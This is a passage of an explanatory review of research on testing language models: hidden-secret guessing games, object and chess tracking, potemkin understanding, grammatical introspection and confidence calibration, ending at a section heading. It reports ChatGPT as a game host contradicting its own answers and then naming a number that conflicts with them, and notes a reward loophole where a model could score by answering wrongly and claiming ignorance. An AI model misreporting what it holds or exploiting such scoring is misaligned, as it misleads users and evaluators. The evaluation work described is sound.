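In a guessing game, a host without a secret can still avoid contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this with Bulls and Cows, in which the host chooses a five-digit number without repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. A host with no number could stay consistent by picking any number that fits its earlier answers and scoring the new guess against it. In simulations, a player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. A devious host that always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible would also stay consistent, but it would lengthen the game to 8.37 guesses.

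Such a host must check every earlier answer each time it speaks, which is difficult. In the simulations, a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. A host that ignored the history contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games.

In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice, and it contradicted itself in every one, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of each game, the player gave up and asked for the number. In four games, ChatGPT named a number that conflicted with at least four of its answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten.

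The sample is small and comes from one account on one day, all in Turkish. Contradictions alone also can't show that the number never existed, because a host that keeps its number but compares digits badly will contradict itself too. To avoid both problems, Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having ordinary software pick the number, score the guesses and publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess. At the end, the player checks the revealed number against the fingerprint, which would expose any switch.

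Checking for contradictions is still useful, and a tester can try to provoke them. In the version of Twenty Questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the simulated player sometimes guesses a word that the model's earlier answers have ruled out, and the model loses if it says yes. But a model that passes may only be good at keeping its answers consistent. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten items and told them to choose one secretly. After every turn, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had chosen. When the items were everyday objects and other entities, GPT-4o never visibly contradicted itself, but the item it named changed at least once in every dialogue, and on average at 23% of the turns.

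### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, use arithmetic to test whether a model has stored a number. They define *latent state persistence* as the ability to hold and use something across several turns without writing it down. The conversation begins with a request that the model think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and a reply confirming that it has. They then ask "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on in separate copies of the conversation, 200 times for each number.

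If the model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers to the ten questions should add up to 1. It might say yes to 7 in 60% of the copies and yes to 3 in the other 40%. The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which means they almost always answered "no" whichever number they were asked about. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64.

Three models scored close to 1 or somewhat above it, but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number, because a model that said yes at random a tenth of the time would also score 1. A model that remembered its choice would score 1 however many numbers it chose from. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with 20, so its score for ten looks like a coincidence. Most of its "yes" answers were for 7, which is also the number people pick most often when asked for one.

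Huang and colleagues also tested models with a magic trick, in which the model thinks of four numbers, repeats them, moves some around, sets one aside and discards the rest until one remains. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number always equals the one it set aside. Models that answered directly succeeded at most 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, succeeded in all 150 trials, and o3-mini in 97% of them. But a reasoning model can invent four numbers at the last step and work through the whole routine in its written reasoning. Its success therefore shows that it can follow the steps, but not whether it had any numbers when it first said it did. A model could also pass by naming the same number twice.

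### No stored state, or a state tracked badly

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to secretly choose one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 yes-no questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. A model can contradict itself because it never stored the secret or because it stored the secret but made mistakes when using it, and the two failures are easy to confuse.

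They attribute the contradictions to the model never having stored a chosen object. To test this, they told the model at each step which object it was supposed to have chosen, and the number of trials with contradictions fell only to 158. When they also supplied the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on, it was still 145. Most of the failures therefore remained when the model had nothing left to remember, which suggests they came from errors in comparing objects rather than from the lack of a stored one. The test is also very strict, because a model that makes one mistake in 200 questions has only a 29% chance of answering 250 without any.

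Giving the model the secret is a good control for any test of this kind. In Hangman, private notes that contained the word raised Qwen3 235B's score from 12% to 100%, so it could evidently play the game and lacked only the word. If a model still fails when given the secret, it has a different weakness.

Many tasks need no secret, because the model can work out the current state from what it has received. One example is the *n-back* task, which psychologists use to study working memory. The participant sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a spatial version in which each item is a grid with an X in one cell. The models received the grids as either text or pictures. All the earlier grids remained in the conversation, so the models could in principle look back at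 them.

The small models tested, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had to answer with a single symbol, without reasoning first. With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had some success at 1-back, but its sensitivity (d′) was close to zero at 2-back and 3-back. It did better with text, but its performance also dropped sharply as *n* rose.

Difficulty in reading the pictures can't easily explain this. When Liang and colleagues showed the same model one grid at a time and asked where the X was, it was right 77% to 82% of the time with pictures and only 54% to 70% of the time with text. A bias against answering "match" can't explain it alone either. At 2-back and 3-back, the probabilities the model assigned to its two possible answers barely distinguished real matches from the rest. Whichever grid the instructions specified, these probabilities best fitted a comparison with the previous one, so the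 model was comparing the wrong grids even though it had received the right ones.

### Following objects and chess pieces

In the shell game, a ball sits under one of several identical cups, someone shuffles them, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time on an existing video benchmark of this game. Some of the cups in the benchmark were transparent or looked different from the others, so a model could find the ball without following the shuffle. On the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, where guessing would give 33%.

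Liu and Lee then made their own videos of cups and face-down cards, with three identical objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Every model they tested, all from early 2026 or before, scored near chance. Most could locate the ball when nothing moved, so they understood the question, but a single swap sharply reduced their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had trouble even without swaps, because it described a series of moves that never happened. It was almost always right when asked where the ball had been at the start of the same videos.

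Liu and Lee prove that, assuming a widely held conjecture is true, a model of this type can't track five or more identical objects in arbitrarily long videos if it answers directly. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. They trained Molmo2, an open model, to write down the object's path before answering, and it scored over 90%.

The theorem can't explain the failures with three cups and one swap, because it applies only to five or more objects and arbitrarily long sequences. Gemini's written reasoning suggests a simpler cause, that it misread the swaps. It kept a sensible list of which cup had moved where, but many of the moves were wrong. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near chance on Liu and Lee's videos but 56% on another benchmark, where arrows drawn on the video mark each swap. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but these scores fit the idea that the models had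 more trouble seeing the swaps than keeping track of them.

A model can be tested on chess without seeing the board, because the list of moves determines exactly where every piece stands. A program can then check the model's answer square by square. A tester can make a minimal pair from two game records that differ in one early move, such as a knight going to f3 in one and h3 in the other, and ask what is on f3 several moves later. A model that has only learned what positions usually look like will tend to put the knight on f3 in both games.

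In chess, the test has to give the model the moves but not the resulting position. *ChessQA* (2025) lists earlier chess tests and separates those where the model must give the board after a series of moves from those where it sees the board and must choose the best move. A model can do well on the second kind without tracking anything, because the prompt includes the position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million games to train models to give the complete position after every move, not just at the end. Checking every move also lets a tester find where the model first gets the board wrong, which isn't possible with a single question about the final position.

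## Checking whether a model understands what it can explain

A model can recite the rules of chess and still move a knight illegally. People who can explain a subject clearly can usually apply it, so teachers treat a good explanation as evidence of understanding. This evidence may be weaker for a model, because it was trained on many explanations written by people.

### Why a few questions are enough for a student

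*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Asking for a definition exposes the mistake, so the teacher doesn't have to check hundreds of poems.

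They put this formally. An *interpretation* of a concept is a rule, f, that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid examples, and f* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, S, with this property:

for every f in H, if f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

No person can answer every question in a keystone correctly and still misunderstand the concept, but this guarantee covers only H, the set of interpretations people might hold. A model might have an interpretation outside H that agrees with the correct one, f*, on the keystone questions and differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's fake villages.

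*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that training doesn't force a model to connect explaining long multiplication with doing it, because predicting the next word of an explanation is a different task from continuing "56 × 76 =" with 4256. There is also some evidence that models go wrong in different ways from people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three models gave for solving visual puzzles. When a model's rule worked but wasn't the intended one, the rule was less likely to mention objects. People's unintended rules showed no such drop.

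### The potemkin experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models current in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct.

The models then had to use the concepts. In classification, they labeled whether an example fit the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as including a particular word. In editing, they changed an example so that it fit the concept or stopped fitting it.

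In one item that Mancoridis and colleagues describe, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then chose "soft" to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out". When asked, it recognized that the two words don't rhyme. In another item, GPT-4o correctly said that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then gave an impossible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where anything between 5 and 9 would have worked.

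The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong, so for that task the researchers doubled the error rate:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing. The overall rate for classification was 0.55, so the models got about 27% of the questions wrong. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.44, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55.) The rate for both generation and editing was 0.40, which is an ordinary error rate because guessing wouldn't help much with either task. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the doubling inflates the results and halves all three figures to undo it, but only the classification figure needs halving.

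Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation and editing, with 23% and 29% wrong. Qwen2-VL got 62% and 52% wrong. The differences between subjects were larger still. These are the error rates averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

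### How much of this is misunderstanding?

Some of the tasks are hard. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. One generation task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A student who understood the idea could still get this wrong. Each model also gave only one answer per concept, so GPT-4o's 78% error rate on generation in game theory is seven wrong answers out of nine.

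The models did worst at recognizing psychological biases but best at writing examples of them. They wrote good examples 84% of the time, which seems hard to do without having these concepts. To test recognition, the models were given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and their answers were compared with the majority opinion of three psychologists. Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements about an ambiguous post, whereas a model that writes its own example can make the bias obvious.

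Another objection in the LessWrong critique is that the study didn't test people, who can also memorize definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme is a good example, but hand-picked cases can't show how often people would fail. Some people show this gap too. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites research on people with certain clinical conditions who can identify what someone else believes but fail to use that knowledge to predict what that person will do.

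Defining a concept may also be too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by simulating a stricter exam that required the definition plus several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. When the exam required only the definition, models understood 19% of concepts. When it also required four correct classifications, they understood 40%. The researchers call this a modest gain, though it's more than double. Ten out of ten is also a demanding standard, since a model that was right 85% of the time on every concept would meet it for only 20% of them.

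The study doesn't show how much a correct definition reveals about a model's understanding. That would require comparing concepts the model defined correctly with those it got wrong, and there were only 13 wrong definitions. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Its models had to describe a good strategy for competing in a market and carry one out. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 27% of 135 cases but acted correctly in only one.

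GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of instructions its descriptions and actions were each correct 26% of the time. The paper says this closed the gap, but its table still lists a gap of 15% there, apparently because some correct descriptions came with wrong actions and as many wrong descriptions came with correct actions. If so, across all the instructions GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 8 of the 36 cases it described correctly (22%) and 12 of the 99 it didn't (12%). A correct description was weak evidence of a correct action, and with so few cases the difference could be luck.

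### Does the model agree with itself?

A model might hold a slightly wrong but stable idea of a concept, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in a separate conversation and asked whether each one fitted the concept.

GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31%, compared with 50% for random answers. The rate was only about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so the incoherence that the paper emphasizes was almost absent from some models of the same period. Their answers could still be consistently wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

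Another test began with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote and answered related questions, then graded both its answers and versions in which it had planted a subtle mistake. A grade counted as wrong if it marked an original answer incorrect or an altered one correct. On average, models' grades were wrong 31% of the time, and o3-mini's were wrong 33% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

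Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But other errors raise the figure without necessarily showing that the model misunderstands the concept. For example, it may write an ambiguous question or insert a "mistake" that leaves the answer correct.

The potemkin benchmark study shows that a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it. Its error rates describe older models and probably overstate how much those models misunderstood. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026.

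### Asking about grammar

A model may also have knowledge that its answers to direct questions don't reveal. Grammar is a good place to look for this because a tester can measure the knowledge without asking about it. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the tester can check which sentence in a minimal pair, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", it assigns a higher probability.

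Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared this measure with direct questions in 21 open models, using 1,048 pairs. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's preference according to its probabilities is:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model about the sentences in eight ways, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. When a question offered a choice between the two sentences, they presented the sentences in both orders and averaged the results.

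All the models beat chance by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular pairs, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. So a small model may answer a question about grammar wrongly but still follow the rule when it writes. A large model's answer may be better than its probabilities, perhaps because the model can draw on what grammar books say.

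Song and colleagues then tested for *privileged self-knowledge*, which means knowing something about yourself that a similar outsider couldn't work out. Nisbett and Wilson set the same standard for people when they compared self-reports with an observer's guesses. Song and colleagues used other models as the observers, and correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of any other model, even a nearly identical one.

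The choice of comparison matters because any model resembles itself more than it resembles an unrelated model. If Llama's answers fit Llama's probabilities better than they fit Qwen's, that may only reflect Llama's training. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of the OLMo-2 model that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The first experiment used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't reveal self-knowledge. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment gave the same result for choosing the next word in news articles, encyclopedia entries, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

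This is fairly good evidence that these models' answers about grammar don't come from inspecting their own probabilities. The correlations were all small, though, at 0.25 or less, so a slight advantage for self-knowledge would have been hard to detect. Song and colleagues say larger commercial models might do better, but they couldn't test most of these because the companies don't release the necessary probabilities. The result also concerns only knowledge of language, and studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour have had more positive results.

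### The case for trusting explanations

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend explanation as evidence of understanding. We need to know whom to trust and learn from, often before we have seen much of their work. Even a long record of success can mislead if it covers only routine cases. Asking someone to explain the principle is quicker, and Queloz and Beckmann argue that it can also be more reliable, because a person who grasps how the parts of a subject fit together can handle unfamiliar cases.

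Their argument relies on a link between understanding and compression. Let L(D) be the length of a full description of some data, L(M) the length of a model of the subject (here, a set of principles in someone's head), and L(D|M) what is left to describe once you have the principles. The principles compress the data if:

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

A person who can state a short principle that accounts for many cases has probably found a real pattern. An hourly record of rain or no rain takes 24 symbols a day, but someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can record just when the rain starts and any exceptions. Kepler similarly reduced decades of observations of the planets to three laws.

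This is plausible for Kepler, who had to find the laws himself, but a model can learn their wording from a textbook. In terms of the formula, reciting the laws shows that the model has stored M. Only its predictions about new cases can show that it uses M to make L(D|M) small.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that human understanding takes a simple form partly because people have to demonstrate it and teach it to each other. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, and may develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. If so, poor explanations are weak evidence about a model's competence, just as good ones are. They accept that a model can explain something well without understanding it, and they recommend further testing with hypothetical and difficult cases, which amount to discrimination tests.

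### Changing a familiar case

A tester can change one detail of a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as with the five-legged puma. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

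Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. Every model did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and was right 91% of the time overall.

The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Some models could reproduce as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorized a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, as we'd expect if it was recalling the answer.

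The models used a trick interpretation for 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. If we count those as hits and false alarms, d′ is about 0.95 and the criterion, c, is about −0.47, so the models could partly tell the versions apart but leaned towards finding a trick. The lean is understandable because "How is that possible?" suggests there is something to explain, but the same question misled people much less often. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that do.

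Altering a task doesn't always lower a model's score by much. *A2RBench* (2026) replaced the familiar symbols in abstract puzzles with others, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 39.3% to 34.8%. On new variations of the puzzles, it scored 41.0%, compared with 39.8% on the originals. Its low scores on both suggest that the puzzles were hard for it, not that it had memorized them.

Some inconsistency between versions is ordinary error. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, and presented each problem in two ways. On the shortest chains, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97% of the time. On the longest, it averaged 73.1% but got both right 56.8% of the time. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 53% of the time (0.731²), so the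 drop from 73.1% to 56.8% doesn't show that the presentation caused the mistakes.

Another way to alter a case is to remove information the answer depends on. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from example sentences. Three leading models sometimes gave answers they couldn't have derived from the altered puzzle. They may have remembered the published solution or guessed from better-known languages, and the paper doesn't try to separate the two.

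### A procedure for one concept

Suppose a model gives a good definition of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money or effort you can't get back. The tester then checks whether the model can recognize the fallacy, apply the idea and handle an altered case.

To test recognition, the tester writes short stories, half of which contain the fallacy, and asks the model whether each one does. The stories should be clear enough for several people to agree on the answers. Ten stories aren't enough to judge a single concept, because a model that guesses will get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

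To test whether a model can apply the concept of the sunk cost fallacy, the tester describes a situation without naming the fallacy. For example, Ana has paid £80 for a non-refundable theatre ticket, but she feels ill and would rather stay at home. Should she go to avoid wasting the £80? A model that can use the concept will answer that the money is gone either way. If the task has extra conditions, such as including a particular word or not repeating any numbers, the tester should also set a task that has the same conditions but doesn't require the concept. A model that fails both tasks may only have trouble with the conditions.

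In the altered version, the theatre gives refunds, but only to people who come to the box office that evening. Ana would get her £80 back by going, so the money is now a sensible reason to go and the memorized answer is wrong. As with any minimal pair, the model should get credit only if it answers both versions correctly. A third version, with a different name and a concert instead of a play but still no refunds, shows whether the model also fails when the changes don't affect the answer.

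People should try the altered cases before the model does. Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their riddles had valid answers they hadn't intended, and had to revise their scoring. The tester should also write new cases for each round, since published ones may end up in a later model's training data. It also helps to test concepts the model defines badly, because only comparing them with the ones it defines well can show whether a good definition predicts success on the cases.

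## Checking whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A model that sometimes gets things wrong is far more useful if it can signal which answers to double-check. Testers often ask the model how confident it is, and it adds something like "I'm 90% sure" to its answer. This is another self-description, but it is unusually easy to test because a tester can compare it with a record of which answers were right.

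*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *Confidence discrimination* is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can be perfect on one of these measures and very poor on the other.

### Two toy models

Suppose model A gives 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Model B gets half of its answers right, and its stated confidence is 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It is very overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every mistake.

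The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Model A's ECE is zero. With ten equal bins, all of model B's answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 97% and the accuracy is 50%, so its ECE is 0.47. The *Brier score* averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and model A again does better, scoring 0.21 to model B's 0.45.

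AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures confidence discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives its three right answers 90%, 80% and 80%, and its two wrong answers 80% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four and ties in two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 1.

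A developer could easily repair model B by replacing 99% with 100% and 95% with 0%, but no similar replacement would help model A. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) explains that relabelling confidences without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

A model can also get a high AUROC if its confidence only reflects how hard each question is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times, always with full confidence, and the hard one right once, always with zero confidence. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. These scores would help a user decide which question to look up, but not which of the ten answers to a question to believe.

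### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer judging whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from its threshold for saying yes. If its sensitivity, d′, is low, most of the evidence lies near the threshold, so its right and wrong answers get similar confidence even though it is judging itself as well as possible.

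With a d′ of 1 and no answer bias, an ideal observer gets 69% of the scans right and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right and its AUROC is about 0.80. An AUROC of 0.66 may therefore be the best possible score on one task and a poor one on another.

Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d′*, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the tester collected. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers.

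In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

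The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' ratings used much, but not all, of the available information. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. DeepSeek was better at its task, which raised its AUROC and made its confidence look more informative than it was.

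The correction isn't perfect. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on d′ and on a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings.

### Questions without two choices

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers. A question like "Who painted this?" has no equivalent of a healthy scan and a collapsed one, so the usual d′ can't be calculated. Some researchers get round this by treating right and wrong answers as the two categories.

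In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) objects that this workaround takes both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The M-ratio then comes out near 1 for any model, and the remaining variation mostly reflects how spread out the confidences are for right and wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean accept that the workaround may break the theory's assumptions. They still prefer meta-d′ for genuine two-choice tasks, where Cacioli's objection doesn't apply.

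For open-ended questions, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence)/H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, which makes H one bit. It marks half its answers "high" and half "low", and gets 80% of the high ones and 20% of the low ones right. About 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the measure is 0.28. Model A would score 0 and model B would score 1.

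Cacioli tested four small open-weight models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, 224,000 answers in all. The confidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. These are the results for the 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Right answers | meta-I₂ᵣ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
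| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the base Llama's accuracy by 26 percentage points, to 74.0%, but Gemma's by only 17, to 80.1%. All four models' confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on science and technology.

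The new measure ranked the models exactly as AUROC did, so it solved a theoretical problem but didn't change any conclusions here. Cacioli writes that Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both sets of questions, but according to the paper's table, Mistral's was less informative on the second set.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but Cacioli has withdrawn that finding. The automatic scorer had rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence. Compared with human marking, it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and the model fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. With any measure of this kind, a marking error that affects wordy models more than terse ones can reverse the ranking.

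### The numbers models choose

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were right.

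Changing the scale didn't spread out the models' confidence ratings much. With a range of 60 to 100, the ratings clustered even closer to the top. With a range of 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings clearly outside the range 21% of the time, and most ratings from every model were still multiples of five.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Averaged over seven models (the six plus an older Llama), the M-ratio was 0.82 on that scale, 0.76 from 0 to 100, and 0.70 from 0 to 5. The improvement persisted at different temperatures and with reworded prompts.

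However, they calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings in the way Cacioli criticizes. They also had to split the ratings into high and low at either 90% or 95% of the scale. The choice of cut-off may favour some scales, because a model that often answers 95 out of 100 can answer 19 out of 20, but has no whole-number equivalent on a scale from 0 to 5. The finding that ratings crowd together is solid because it rests on a simple count, but the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale needs confirming with AUROC, which doesn't require a cut-off.

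### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each trivia question to a model in one conversation and, in another, asked whether it knew the answer. They then calculated a d′, counting a hit when the model claimed to know an answer it got right and a false alarm when it claimed to know one it got wrong. They don't divide this by anything, so Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio doesn't apply. The two middle columns below follow from the error rates they report:

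| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 51.2% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's claims about what it knew matched its results 90.7% of the time, the highest rate among the three commercial models. But it would have scored 92.7% by claiming to know every answer, and it claimed to know the answers to 88% of the questions it got wrong.

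The training method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes, and moves the original towards the copies that score best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one point if its claim to know, or not to know, matches the result. If only the match earned a point, a model could score perfectly by answering every question wrong and saying it didn't know any of the answers.

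All five small models improved, to a d′ of between 0.89 and 1.02. When Park and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as a graded confidence, the three Qwen models reached an AUROC of about 0.75. The improvement carried over to a prompt the models hadn't seen in training, which invited them to reply "I don't know". With this prompt, Qwen2.5-3B's choice to answer or decline matched its actual performance 78% of the time, up from 60%.

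Park and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply recognizing familiar topics. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented facts, then gave it the confidence training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model was using its own knowledge.

This is much weaker evidence than it looks. After the training, the model got 51.09% of these questions right, and its claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results 48.97% of the time. Saying "no" to every question would have matched 48.91% of the time. These figures fit a d′ of 0.65 only if the model said "no" almost every time, so the d′ depends on a tiny number of "yes" answers.

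### Failing to name a word

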